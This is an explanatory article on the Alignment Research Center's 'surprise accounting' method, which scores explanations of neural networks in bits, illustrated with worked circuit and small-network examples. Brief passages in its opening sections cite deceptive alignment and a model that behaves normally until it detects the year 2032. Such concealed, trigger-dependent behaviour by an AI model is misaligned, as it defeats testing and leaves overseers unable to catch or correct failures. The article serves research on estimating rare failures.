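# Surprise accounting: judging explanations of neural networks without requiring that people can read them

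## What is surprise accounting, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Surprise accounting is a proposed way of scoring explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. The score is measured in bits, information theory's unit of improbability, and does not depend on whether a person can read the explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, named the method in June 2024. Its researchers want explanations that a machine could use to work out how often an AI system will do something disastrous, even when the true rate is so low that no practical amount of testing would reveal a single case.

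Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, shortly after leaving OpenAI, and has since left ARC too. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes the group as having a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract. The staff give up on an algorithm once they can plausibly describe how it would eventually fail, often before anyone has built it. They admit that this may lead them to miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic networks. That limitation is relevant to surprise accounting, which also began as theory.

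### What there is to explain

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. An image or a passage of text goes in as one such list. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed rule to each sum (a common one, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero). The results, called activations, go to the next layer, and the last layer's results are the output. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them a little at a time in whatever direction improves the outputs on a large set of examples.

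Anyone with a copy of a neural network can print out every weight and, for any particular input, every activation, but the printout doesn't show why the network behaves as it does. If a network labels nearly every photograph of a dog correctly, or never recommends a poison, that behavior is the combined result of an enormous number of multiplications. Explaining it means deriving it from the weights in some better way than running the network on every input.

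Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) express the behavior in question as a probability. They take a model M, an input distribution D, and a test C that returns 1 for outputs of the kind that matters and 0 for all others. They want to know the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn at random from D. In the running example of ARC's September 2024 post *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, M is an AI engineering assistant and C detects suggestions that would cause large-scale harm. The probability is a tail probability if it is so small that a practical number of random samples would almost never include a case. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the task of estimating it low probability estimation.

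### Why sampling misses rare failures

The obvious way to measure a network's failure rate is to sample N inputs at random, run the network on each, and report the fraction on which it fails. This works very well for common failures and requires no understanding of the network.

Estimating a failure rate from N random draws stops working once the probability of failure falls well below 1/N. If a failure has probability p, the chance that N independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)^N. With a million draws and p = 10^-10, the expected number of failures is one ten-thousandth, so the estimate is zero about 9,999 times out of 10,000. With p = 10^-20 the estimate is also almost always zero, even though the failure rate is ten billion times lower. A million draws without a failure support only an upper limit on p, which is about three in a million at 95 percent confidence by a standard statistical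 rule. Mark Xu of ARC reasoned the same way in a July 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, saying that after a million clean samples the rate cannot be much more than one in a million, or the failure would have shown up.

Even very small failure probabilities can matter when a model answers enough queries. At a billion queries a day, a failure with probability 10^-10 happens about once every ten days, while one with probability 10^-20 happens about once in 270 million years. Models now handle such volumes, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) starts from models that answer billions of queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain that a model can give only safe answers in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information somewhere in the billions of requests that follow.

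A failure that is rare in testing can also become common in use, because its probability depends on the distribution of inputs, and real inputs may not resemble the test inputs. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Convincing signs of 2032 hardly ever occur in test inputs from years earlier, but they are everywhere from January 2032. A failure that had perhaps a one-in-a-trillion chance then becomes the ordinary case, even though the weights haven't changed. According to the Alignment Research Center post, even without such a shift, a small constant failure rate can be low enough to escape notice in training and high enough to cause a catastrophe eventually, because a system typically spends more time in use than in training.

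Developers have better tools than plain sampling. Red teams search for inputs that trigger bad behavior. Importance sampling makes the rare event artificially common, then corrects for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses deliberately unsafe variants of a model to estimate probabilities around 10^-4 with 500 samples, where plain sampling would need about 10,000 to see one case. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the worst queries in a modest test to as many as a thousand times more queries. This research is growing quickly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists nine recent papers on rare behaviors of language models, seven of them from 2026.

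All of these tools, though, work by provoking the failure or something close to it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worry about failures that no practical search would provoke. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* mentions deceptive alignment in particular, in which a harmful system behaves well throughout training. If a search can't find the bad input, the probability of failure has to be estimated from the network's internals, and that requires some kind of explanation.

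### Circuits, proofs and heuristic explanations

The most familiar kind of explanation is the human-readable circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that a researcher selects and describes in words. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the 2024 post that named the method, uses a well-known example from an image-processing network. Two neurons (single units in a layer) detect curves, one in an early layer and one in a later layer. The weights between them form a five-by-five grid of numbers, small enough for a person to see how the later detector builds on the earlier one. But the grid leaves out the rest of the network. There could be an "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the first neuron's contribution, and a researcher who looks only at the grid is assuming there isn't one.

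A formal proof leaves no such gap. It derives a statement about the network from the weights, such as that at least 90 percent of its answers are correct, in steps that a machine can check. When there are few enough possible inputs, running the network on all of them is a proof. Researchers have found much shorter proofs for very small networks, but ARC's researchers consider provable guarantees unworkable for large ones. A proof has to cover every way in which the parts might interact, including ways that play no role in the behavior. For example, it might have to show that nothing in the network adds up to an anti-curve detector, which is much harder than noticing that nobody has found one. A proof also has to allow for the worst case in each interaction, and these allowances add up until the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

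A heuristic explanation is a formal deductive argument whose conclusion is not certain. It assumes that parts of a system are unrelated unless someone has pointed out structure linking them, so its conclusion may be revised if someone later does. The standard example is the share of pi's decimal digits that are zeros. Nobody has proved what that share is. Scientific American's *Do the Digits of Pi Actually Contain All of Shakespeare?* points out that, for all anyone knows, the fives could stop for good after the quadrillionth digit. Google DeepMind's *Normality of mathematical constants*, an entry in a library of formally stated conjectures, still listed the underlying question as open in May 2026. But there is no known reason for pi to favor any digit, so one can treat the digits as random and predict that a tenth of them are zeros. William Shanks published 607 decimals in 1853, calculated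 by hand, and the tally in Samora (2026), *The Afterlife of Pi*, shows 58 zeros against a prediction of about 61. Shanks's digits are not a checked modern value, but tests on trillions of computed digits also agree with the prediction.

This argument relies by default on the presumption of independence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines this as estimating the probability of two events A and B both happening as P(A) × P(B), when we have estimates for each probability but don't know how the events are related. The paper's example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, the probability of both is about 1/(ln N)^2. This gives an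 estimate of roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100.

The same argument gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, but that estimate is badly wrong. One of any two neighboring numbers is even, so there are no such pairs after 2 and 3, and the estimate falls to zero once someone notices this. The twin prime estimate also needs revising, though less drastically. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections lower the estimate, and all the known corrections together raise it by about 30 percent. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the probability produced by such an argument accounts for luck, but not for the possibility that somebody overlooked a connection. This is a serious weakness in a safety estimate, because an overlooked connection is just what one would fear.

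The method can estimate probabilities that are too small to measure by sampling. For example, SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into a string of 256 ones and zeros. If we treat the output digits as unbiased and independent, the chance that a given input produces all zeros is 2^-256, or about 10^-77. Christiano and colleagues also see a difference in kind between heuristic arguments and tests. They concede that a thousand random tests of a program that all give the same result are stronger evidence than a heuristic argument, but the tests would come out the same if someone had scrambled the program's code beyond recognition. Such tests make it very likely that there is a reason for the result, but they don't show what the reason is.

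### Bits of surprise

An event of probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise. A fair coin landing heads carries one bit, ten heads in a row carry ten bits, and a certainty carries none. An all-zero output from SHA-256 would carry 256 bits. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their bits add, which makes an accounting possible.

Shanks's decimals of pi provide a small example. They contain only 44 sevens, a shortage that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan noted in a posthumous publication. It could reflect a property of pi or ordinary fluctuation. If the digits are random, the chance of so few sevens is a little over 1 percent, which is between six and seven bits of surprise. But De Morgan had no reason to single out the seven before seeing the counts. The chance that at least one of the ten digits falls that far short is about 11 percent, or just over three bits, which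 is not very surprising. The other three bits or so come from picking one digit out of ten after seeing the counts.

ARC's proposal extends this accounting to explanations of neural networks. It adds the bits of surprise in the explanation itself, meaning everything in it that merely happened to work out, to the bits of surprise that remain in the network's behavior for someone who has the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

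The idea goes back to November 2022, when Christiano and colleagues put a rough version of it in an appendix. They were considering a proof that checks every input. Such a proof is valid, but each of its many steps seems to work out by coincidence, so the result is as surprising as it was before. They proposed asking how much total surprise remains, including surprise that the explanation exists, but wrote that they did not know how to quantify surprise at the explanation's existence. The 2024 post gave a way to count surprise and a worked example.

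The total does not depend on whether a person can understand the explanation. If a network has memorized a list of facts, a table of those facts is a good enough explanation, provided that no other explanation has a lower total. An explanation could also be a file as long and as unreadable as the weights. ARC's researchers accept this because a computer can try to minimize a score that needs no human judge, much as training already adjusts weights. They hope to find explanations automatically in this way. Their later conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that estimates based on suitable explanations can be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation.

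A low bit count may not be a good standard for understanding, since a lookup table or an unreadable file can meet it. Even if the standard is good, explanations that meet it may not yield tail probabilities for networks that people actually use. An explanation might use very few bits to account for nearly everything a network ordinarily does and still leave out the one rare combination of activations that leads to disaster.

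## How are the bits of surprise counted?

The rough version of surprise accounting that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2022 included a scoring formula. Let φ stand for the claim that needs explaining and π for the explanation. An estimator, meaning an algorithm that takes in the explanation and returns a best guess, gives φ a probability, written Ẽ(φ, π). The quality of the explanation is then

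log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|

where |π| is the explanation's length. Higher scores are better. With logarithms to base 2 and length in bits, lengthening an explanation pays off only if each extra bit of length removes more than one bit of surprise. Bayesians judge a hypothesis in much the same way, by adding the logarithm of its prior probability to the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data.

Christiano and colleagues thought this exact form unreasonable, because length is a poor measure of how surprising an explanation is. Some steps in an argument are coincidences, while others follow necessarily. Multiplying out a bracket and finding that two apparently unrelated numbers agree to one part in a thousand each take one line, so a formula based on length counts them equally. But multiplying out a bracket involves no luck, while the agreement between the numbers carries about ten bits of surprise.

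Length can also mislead because a good explanation may be longer than the system it explains. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Stating the rule takes perhaps 200 bits, but a correlation between distant cells may depend on the behavior of one particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe. Some such patterns, like the "gliders" that travel across the grid, nevertheless appear on their own in any large random grid, so their presence is no great coincidence.

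The 2024 formula replaces length with surprise:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

One can think of the surprise of the explanation as the number of free parameters it has, or choices that could have gone differently. The surprise given the explanation is log2(1/p), where p is the probability that someone who accepts the explanation would give the phenomenon. The signs are the reverse of those in the 2022 formula, so a lower total is better.

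Proofs about networks involve a similar trade-off between the length of the proof and the tightness of its guarantee. A proof that a network is at least 0 percent accurate is very short but useless, while a check of every input gives the exact accuracy but is enormously long. There is no obvious way to weigh length against tightness in a proof, whereas the two parts of total surprise are both measured in bits, so we can add them.

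### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

The worked example in the Alignment Research Center post is a small logic circuit. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has eight inputs, which feed both a top half and a bottom half. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, in layers of four, two and one, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs, even though the arrangement of gates looks random.

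Three observations about the gates bring the total down from 256 bits to 23:

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each of the 256 combinations of inputs. Getting TRUE every time is then like flipping 256 heads in a row, which is 256 bits of surprise. Checking each combination would only move those 256 bits into the explanation.

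Stating that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. This count assumes that the two kinds are equally likely, a choice that Hilton, who wrote the post, admits is somewhat arbitrary. An OR gate with two random inputs outputs FALSE only when both are FALSE, which happens a quarter of the time, so the probability of TRUE rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the 256 outputs are independent, the chance that all of them are TRUE is 0.75^256, and the surprise is 256 × log2(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits, which is almost 150 bits less than without the one-bit explanation.

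The NOT gates follow a pattern too. Every wire that enters a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Where the eight inputs enter the circuit, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. In every later layer, either both wires of a pair have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs (eight, then four, then two, then the pair that enters the final gate). The two wires in each pair could have matched or differed, so the pattern adds 15 bits of surprise, one per pair.

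Because of this pattern, the two wires of each pair in the first layer always carry opposite values, which is a correlation of −1. Each layer of gates then halves the correlation, as long as nobody has yet noticed which gates are ANDs and which are ORs. Two counterpart gates have an even chance of being different kinds, in which case opposite inputs produce opposite outputs. If they are the same kind, the correlation disappears on average. Two ANDs with opposite inputs never output TRUE together, and two ORs do so half the time, so the average is a quarter of the time, the same as for two unrelated wires.

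The correlation is therefore −0.5 after one layer of gates, −0.25 after two, and −0.125 at the final OR gate. If that gate's inputs were unrelated, the chance that both are FALSE would be 0.25. A correlation of −0.125 reduces this by an eighth, to 0.21875, so the probability of TRUE is 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 256 × log2(1/0.78125), or about 91.17 bits. Including the pattern adds 15 bits to the total and removes 15.08.

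The rest of the explanation comes from the AND and OR gates. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so specifying this takes seven bits. By De Morgan's law, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so opposite inputs to an AND and an OR always give opposite outputs, and the correlation stays at −1 throughout. The final gate receives a value and its negation, one of which must be TRUE, so no surprise remains in the output.

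The pattern of AND and OR gates would have been useless without the pattern of NOT gates. If the NOT gates were scattered at random, counterpart wires would agree as often as they disagreed, so the probability of TRUE would stay at 0.75 and the total would rise by seven bits, to 114.25. Together, the two patterns add 22 bits and remove more than 106. This suggests that an automatic search by gradient descent, the method of small improvements that trains networks, may struggle, because the very large saving here comes after a step that reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit.

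The best explanation of this circuit happens to be a proof, but explanations don't have to be proofs. For a circuit that computed a function like SHA-256, the best available explanation probably wouldn't be one.

### A network with ten parameters

Hilton designed the circuit to have a neat explanation. A network whose weights come from training is a harder case. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of very small networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. One task is to give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. When the sequence has only two numbers, this is the position of the smaller one.

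The network for two numbers has ten parameters. It takes in the first number, x0, and then the second, x1, and keeps a running state of two neurons. Two weights feed each new number into the state, four carry the old state forward, and four turn the final state into a score for each position. The answer is the position with the higher score. There are only two positions, so the natural estimate of accuracy before any analysis is 50 percent, but the network is wrong on only about one in 13,000 random inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

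ARC's researchers also built a perfect version by hand, which shows the mechanism most clearly because every weight is +1 or −1. Suppose the inputs are 3 and then 5. The input weights turn 3 into the pair (3, −3), and the ReLU replaces the negative number with zero, so the state is (3, 0). The carrying weights turn this into (−3, 3). Adding the new input as (5, −5) gives (2, −2), and the ReLU leaves (2, 0). The scores are 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network picks the first position, which held the 3. In general, one neuron computes x1 − x0 and the other computes x0 − x1, the ReLU sets any negative result to zero, and the scores depend on which neuron is still positive.

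The weights of the trained network are not so tidy. An explanation has to show that they still produce the right answer almost every time, and ARC's researchers counted the surprise in each step of theirs:

- They rescaled the two neurons so that both input weights became +1 or −1. This gives an exactly equivalent network and would have worked whatever the weights were, so it costs nothing.
- They checked the signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four carrying weights was larger or smaller than 1 in size. These are 14 yes-or-no facts, or 14 bits.
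- They deduced how the difference between the two scores depends on the inputs. If one draws x0 and x1 as the axes of a plane, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge the difference is a0·x0 − a1·x1, where a0 and a1 are positive numbers particular to that wedge. This follows from what they had already checked, so it costs nothing.
- Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the diagonal line x0 = x1, so the right answer is the same throughout each wedge. It is enough that the larger of a0 and a1 is the one it should be. Checking this costs four bits.
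- The diagonal runs through the other two wedges, and there the network has to change its answer exactly at the line. This requires a0 and a1 to be equal. They agree to within about one part in 2^11, or 2,048, which is worth 11 bits of surprise in each wedge and 22 in all.

The surprise of the explanation is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. The surprise given the explanation is close to zero, because the calculated accuracy almost exactly matches the measured accuracy.

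Forty bits is a slight overcount, because four of them repeat surprise that was already counted. In each of the four one-sided wedges, only one neuron is on, and the ratio of a0 to a1 is the size of one of the carrying weights. The 14 bits already include the comparison of that weight with 1, so the four later checks could not have failed, and 36 bits are enough.

The error rate also follows from the weights. In each of the two wedges that contain the diagonal, the line where the network changes its answer is tilted from the diagonal by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong only for inputs between this line and the diagonal, so the errors cover about 1/2,048 of a radian in total. Because the inputs are two independent Gaussian numbers, they are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The probability of an error is therefore this angle divided by the 2π radians of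 a full turn, or about 1 in 13,000.

This is a mechanistic estimate, a number deduced from the structure of the network without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. It took a few arithmetic operations, whereas random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. ARC's researchers could easily have made it more precise by calculating exactly how close a0 and a1 were.

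This is a very small example of what ARC wants for tail probabilities. But a failure rate of 1 in 13,000 is easy to measure by sampling, and people found this explanation by looking at the weights. The example shows that the accounting can be done for a trained network. It doesn't show whether a machine could find such an explanation or use one that nobody can read.

### When an explanation is complete

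A total of 40 bits means little by itself, because a better explanation of the same network might total only 20. To judge how low the total can go, ARC's researchers compare it with the number of bits of optimization that went into the system.

The unit comes from *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. Yudkowsky takes the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The bits of optimization are the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. If a single switch decides between a good and a bad outcome, setting it correctly takes one bit. Reaching an outcome that only one in a million random outcomes would match or beat takes about 20 bits. Yudkowsky also describes the quantity as the surprise one would feel at the outcome if nothing had been selecting for it, so it can be compared directly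 with total surprise.

For a network, the possible outcomes are the possible settings of the weights. If one in a trillion random settings would do as well as the trained one, training supplied about 40 bits of optimization.

The number of bits of optimization supplied by training is a lower bound on the total surprise of any explanation that leaves no surprise behind. If such an explanation relies on facts worth s bits, then one random network in 2^s has all of those facts, and every network that has them performs well. At least one random network in 2^s therefore performs well, so training supplied at most s bits. If training supplied exactly s bits, no explanation of this kind can use fewer. If it supplied far fewer, the explanation includes coincidences that training didn't need to produce, and a better one may exist. ARC accordingly defines "full understanding" as a mechanistic estimate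 whose total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization used to select the model.

The logic circuit seems to meet this standard exactly. Hilton chose the gates of the top half at random, copied them in negated form to make the bottom half, and joined the halves with an OR. This fixed the seven gates in the bottom half and whether each of its 14 possible places for a NOT had one. It also fixed the type of the final gate and the match between its two inputs. These add up to 23 binary choices, which equals the total surprise in bits.

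The minimum for a circuit that always outputs TRUE is about 19 bits, not 23, because the paired gates can both be ORs. "(A or B) or (not A or not B)", for example, is always TRUE. Given the pattern of NOT gates, each pair of gates only has to avoid one of four combinations, which takes about 0.4 bits instead of one. Hilton made 23 choices, but circuits that always output TRUE are more common than one in 2^23. The "amount of optimization" therefore depends on whether one counts the choices that went into a system or, as Yudkowsky does, the rarity of the result. The gap is four bits here, but nobody knows how large it would be for a real network.

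For the ten-parameter network, ARC's researchers say that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization, since training probably had to bring a0 and a1 close together to reach such high accuracy. This argument is reasonable, but they didn't count the bits directly. Counting would mean drawing random weights until some of them did as well, which at 40 bits takes about a trillion draws. This is infeasible for large networks, and Yudkowsky concedes in his essay that exact figures can't be obtained for the vast majority of real problems.

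An upper limit is much easier to find. If the weights take up B bits of storage, they have at most 2^B possible settings, and picking one takes at most B bits of optimization. An explanation with a total above B bits cannot be a full understanding, so in practice the rule is more useful for rejecting explanations than for certifying them.

### Lookup tables and region-by-region checks

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center consider a table of memorized facts good enough only if no other explanation has a lower total. Comparing the table's total with the number of bits that training supplied helps to show whether an explanation with a lower total could exist. Suppose someone decides the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin and trains a network until it gets all of them right. A random network would do this about once in 2^1000 tries, so training had to supply about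 1,000 bits. A table of the answers also takes 1,000 bits to write down, and it leaves no surprise. The table is therefore a complete explanation, though it offers no insight because the answers have no pattern.

Now suppose the questions ask whether various numbers are even, and the network has learned to look at the last digit. A table of 1,000 answers still takes 1,000 bits. If a description of the last-digit mechanism needs only 60, the table is far from a complete explanation, even though every entry is correct. Similarly, a table with 256 rows, all TRUE, describes the logic circuit's behavior perfectly but takes 256 bits, over ten times as many as the pattern of gates.

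The analysis of the ten-parameter network was itself close to a table. ARC's researchers call it "brute force" because, after a little preparation, it went through the wedges one at a time. With only six wedges, this took few bits. In deeper networks, the number of regions in which the output follows a single linear formula grows exponentially with depth, while the number of weights grows only linearly. Suppose each added layer doubles the number of regions and adds 1,000 bits of weights. After 40 layers there are about a trillion regions to check, at a bit or more for each, but the weights take up only 40,000 bits.

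Such a check could be correct in every region and still fail the rule by an enormous margin. Training cannot have arranged a trillion separate coincidences with 40,000 bits of weights, so nearly all the successful checks must follow from a much smaller number of facts missing from the explanation. The check would also take far longer than estimating the accuracy by random sampling.

This problem appears even in very small networks. ARC's researchers consider a pure region-by-region check inadequate for a network with 32 parameters, and they used approximate symmetries between its regions to reduce the number of checks. They have not managed to fully explain a network with 432 parameters.

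## How does this differ from ordinary compression?

Surprise accounting differs from ordinary compression because the shortest description of what a network does is not necessarily the best explanation of it. The shortest description of what the logic circuit does is "always TRUE", which explains nothing about its gates. The two look similar because total surprise has the same form as scores that statisticians already use to choose between models of data.

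### Three measures of compression

Minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a rule for choosing a model of some data. In the two-part form given in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), the quantity to minimize is

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data D to someone who already has the model. The 2022 scoring formula has the same two parts, with the signs reversed.

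Code lengths and probabilities are two ways of writing the same thing. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that any probability distribution gives a code in which an outcome of probability p takes log2(1/p) bits, to within one bit. Surprise is also defined as log2(1/p), so L(D | M) and "surprise given the explanation" look the same as formulas.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a related score for statistical models:

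BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L̂

Dividing the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) by 2 ln 2 gives a score in bits, (k/2) log2 n + log2(1/L̂), where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of observations, and L̂ is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 flips. A model of a fair coin has no adjustable parameters and scores 1,000 bits. A model with an adjustable bias scores much better, at about 474 bits, with 5 for the parameter and 469 for the flips. The Alignment Research Center post that named surprise accounting calls total surprise very similar to the BIC, since the surprise of an explanation is roughly a count of its free parameters.

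Kolmogorov complexity drops the statistical model altogether. For a string x it is

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

which is the length of the shortest program p that makes a fixed universal computer U print x. A string of zeros has very low complexity, and a random string has complexity about equal to its length. No algorithm can calculate K(x) for every string, and Yang and colleagues describe MDL as a practical approximation to it.

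### A model that always says TRUE

A reader of the 2024 post asked whether surprise accounting was just MDL. Hilton replied that the two share a basic idea but solve different problems. MDL and the BIC select a model for a dataset, while surprise accounting evaluates an explanation of an existing model.

In Hilton's logic circuit example, the dataset, if there is one, is presumably the 256 combinations of inputs, each paired with the output TRUE. Someone applying MDL to these would pick a circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE. If the circuit has to consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, "x1 or (not x1)" will do. The BIC also favors a model that ignores the inputs. Such a model has one adjustable parameter, the probability of TRUE, and scores 4 bits when that probability is set to 1. For Kolmogorov complexity, a short program that prints TRUE 256 times is enough. None of these models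 explains why Hilton's arrangement of gates never outputs FALSE, although the BIC's 4 bits are far below the 23 bits of the best explanation in Hilton's post.

Such a calculation, by definition, doesn't depend on the original mechanism. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of a function as the code length of the shortest hypothesis that produces it. All circuits that always output TRUE compute the same function, so they all get the same length. Surprise accounting can give them different totals. For example, suppose a circuit has a single gate with x1 on both of its input wires. It always outputs TRUE if the gate is an OR and exactly one wire has a NOT, which is two bits of surprise. Hilton's circuit also always outputs TRUE, but its total is 23 bits.

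Experiments on small networks show the same substitution. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) built networks by hand that perfectly predict strings from simple artificial languages, then used a genetic algorithm to modify them to reduce the total description length. For nested addition formulas, the search started from a network of 967 bits and ended with one of 431 bits that predicted about equally well. This is a very good result if the goal is a small network, but the smaller network can't serve as an explanation of the original because it may work differently.

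Surprise accounting requires the explanation to work through the actual mechanism. The 23-bit explanation compresses the circuit. Writing down an arbitrary circuit with this layout takes 45 bits, one for each of its 15 gates and one for each of the 30 wires that may have a NOT. Someone who knows the patterns of gates needs only 22 bits to fill in the rest. This saves 23 bits, which equals the surprise of the explanation. MDL would count the saving in the explanation's favor, but surprise accounting counts it against the explanation, because only one in 2^23 random circuits would have these patterns, and that coincidence must have a cause (here, Hilton's design).

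Compressing the mechanism isn't enough either. Suppose all seven gates in the top half had been ANDs. Mentioning this would shorten the description of the circuit by seven bits, but it wouldn't help explain why the output is always TRUE, so it would only add seven bits to the total. A fact about the mechanism is worth including only if deducing its consequences makes the behavior less surprising.

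### The reference class

The method's main technical weakness is that these bit counts depend on the choice of reference class, the set of systems from which the circuit supposedly came. Hilton's class contains every circuit with the same layout, where each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR and each wire is equally likely to have a NOT or lack one. This is why Hilton counts one bit for the final OR gate.

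Now suppose that three gates in four are ORs, and repeat the calculation without changing anything else:

| What the explanation includes | Total if half of gates are ORs | Total if three-quarters are ORs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 | 173.6 |
| The final gate is an OR | 107.25 | 106.7 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 107.17 | 122.3 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 25.3 |

With no explanation, the chance of TRUE is now 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 for each input, so the 256 outputs have 173.6 bits of surprise. Noticing that the final gate is an OR adds log2(1/0.75), or about 0.4 bits, but reduces the surprise of the outputs to 106.25 bits, as before. The same observation about the same circuit therefore reduces the total surprise by 67 bits, compared with 149 previously.

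The NOT gates are affected more seriously. Two counterpart gates are now more likely to be the same kind, so the correlation between the two halves fades faster and is almost gone by the final gate. The pattern still takes 15 bits to describe, but it no longer removes any surprise. A search that accepted only improvements would now reject this step and might never reach the full explanation.

The full explanation is still the best of the four by a wide margin, so the choice of class hardly affects their ranking. The choice matters more when deciding whether an explanation is complete, which means comparing its total with the bits of optimization. Changing the class moved that total by more than two bits, even though the circuit stayed the same.

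Other choices are arbitrary too. Another reader pointed out that the explanation must also specify which gate is the OR, and picking one gate out of 15 takes almost four bits. This resembles the problem of singling out the sevens in pi after seeing the counts. The number of bits also depends on the estimator's built-in options. A set of 100 wires has 4,950 pairs, so an explanation that lists which pairs are correlated needs 4,950 yes-or-no entries, but if the estimator has a "track every pair" setting, turning it on takes one bit.

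Ordinary compression also has this problem. Changing the universal computer U changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the string is. This is reassuring for very long strings, but much less so for a total of 23 bits. MDL for networks needs a code for the weights, so somebody has to decide which weights are simple. Abudy and colleagues store each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) takes fewer bits than the smaller number 0.02234 (1,117/50,000).

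Their code also has a practical drawback for finding explanations automatically. It doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can't minimize it, which is why they used a genetic algorithm. The Alignment Research Center post proposes using gradient descent to minimize total surprise. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a smoother option, which replaces exact weights with a probability distribution over weights and penalizes that distribution's distance from a prior. But someone still has to choose the prior, which plays the same role as the reference class.

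Hilton acknowledged in 2024 that the arbitrary choice of reference class was an obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting, and that a paper ARC was preparing on the subject would not resolve the core issue. ARC's researchers also wanted to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or that use "subjective" ones matching no precise prior. This would make the method more flexible but also give whoever does the accounting more ways to lower the total.

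### Has anyone found a better reference class?

ARC's later work mostly avoids the problem. The January 2026 analysis of the ten-parameter network counts 40 bits without naming a reference class. It counts one bit for checking whether a carrying weight was larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value, as if both were equally likely. If the rescaled weights came from a standard Gaussian, an absolute value above 1 would have a 32 percent probability. Two of the four weights are above 1 and two are below, so the four checks would take about 4.4 bits instead of 4. The difference is small, but the checks were also very simple.

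ARC now focuses less on full understanding in the sense of surprise accounting. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) requires only that an explanation be no longer than some fixed multiple of the network's parameter count, and evaluates the resulting estimate by its error for a given amount of computation. One can measure length and error without deciding how surprising each pattern is. Choosing a reference class is therefore less urgent for ARC, though the original question remains open.

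In a 2026 overview of the agenda, one of ARC's researchers suggests treating an unusual set of weights as a typical draw from some other distribution. One would look for a reference class in which the network is ordinary, then describe that class. The researcher admits that many of the ideas in this area are half-baked, and that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

Outside ARC, work on description length offers at least two candidates for real networks. The first is all possible settings of the weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) treats the network's architecture as an implicit prior, under which a hypothesis gets a short code if a large share of the possible weight settings come close to it. The code length is the logarithm of one over that share. It has the same form as Yudkowsky's bits of optimization, which makes it a natural yardstick for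 a total. It still depends on how one measures volume in the space of weights and how close a setting must come to the hypothesis to count.

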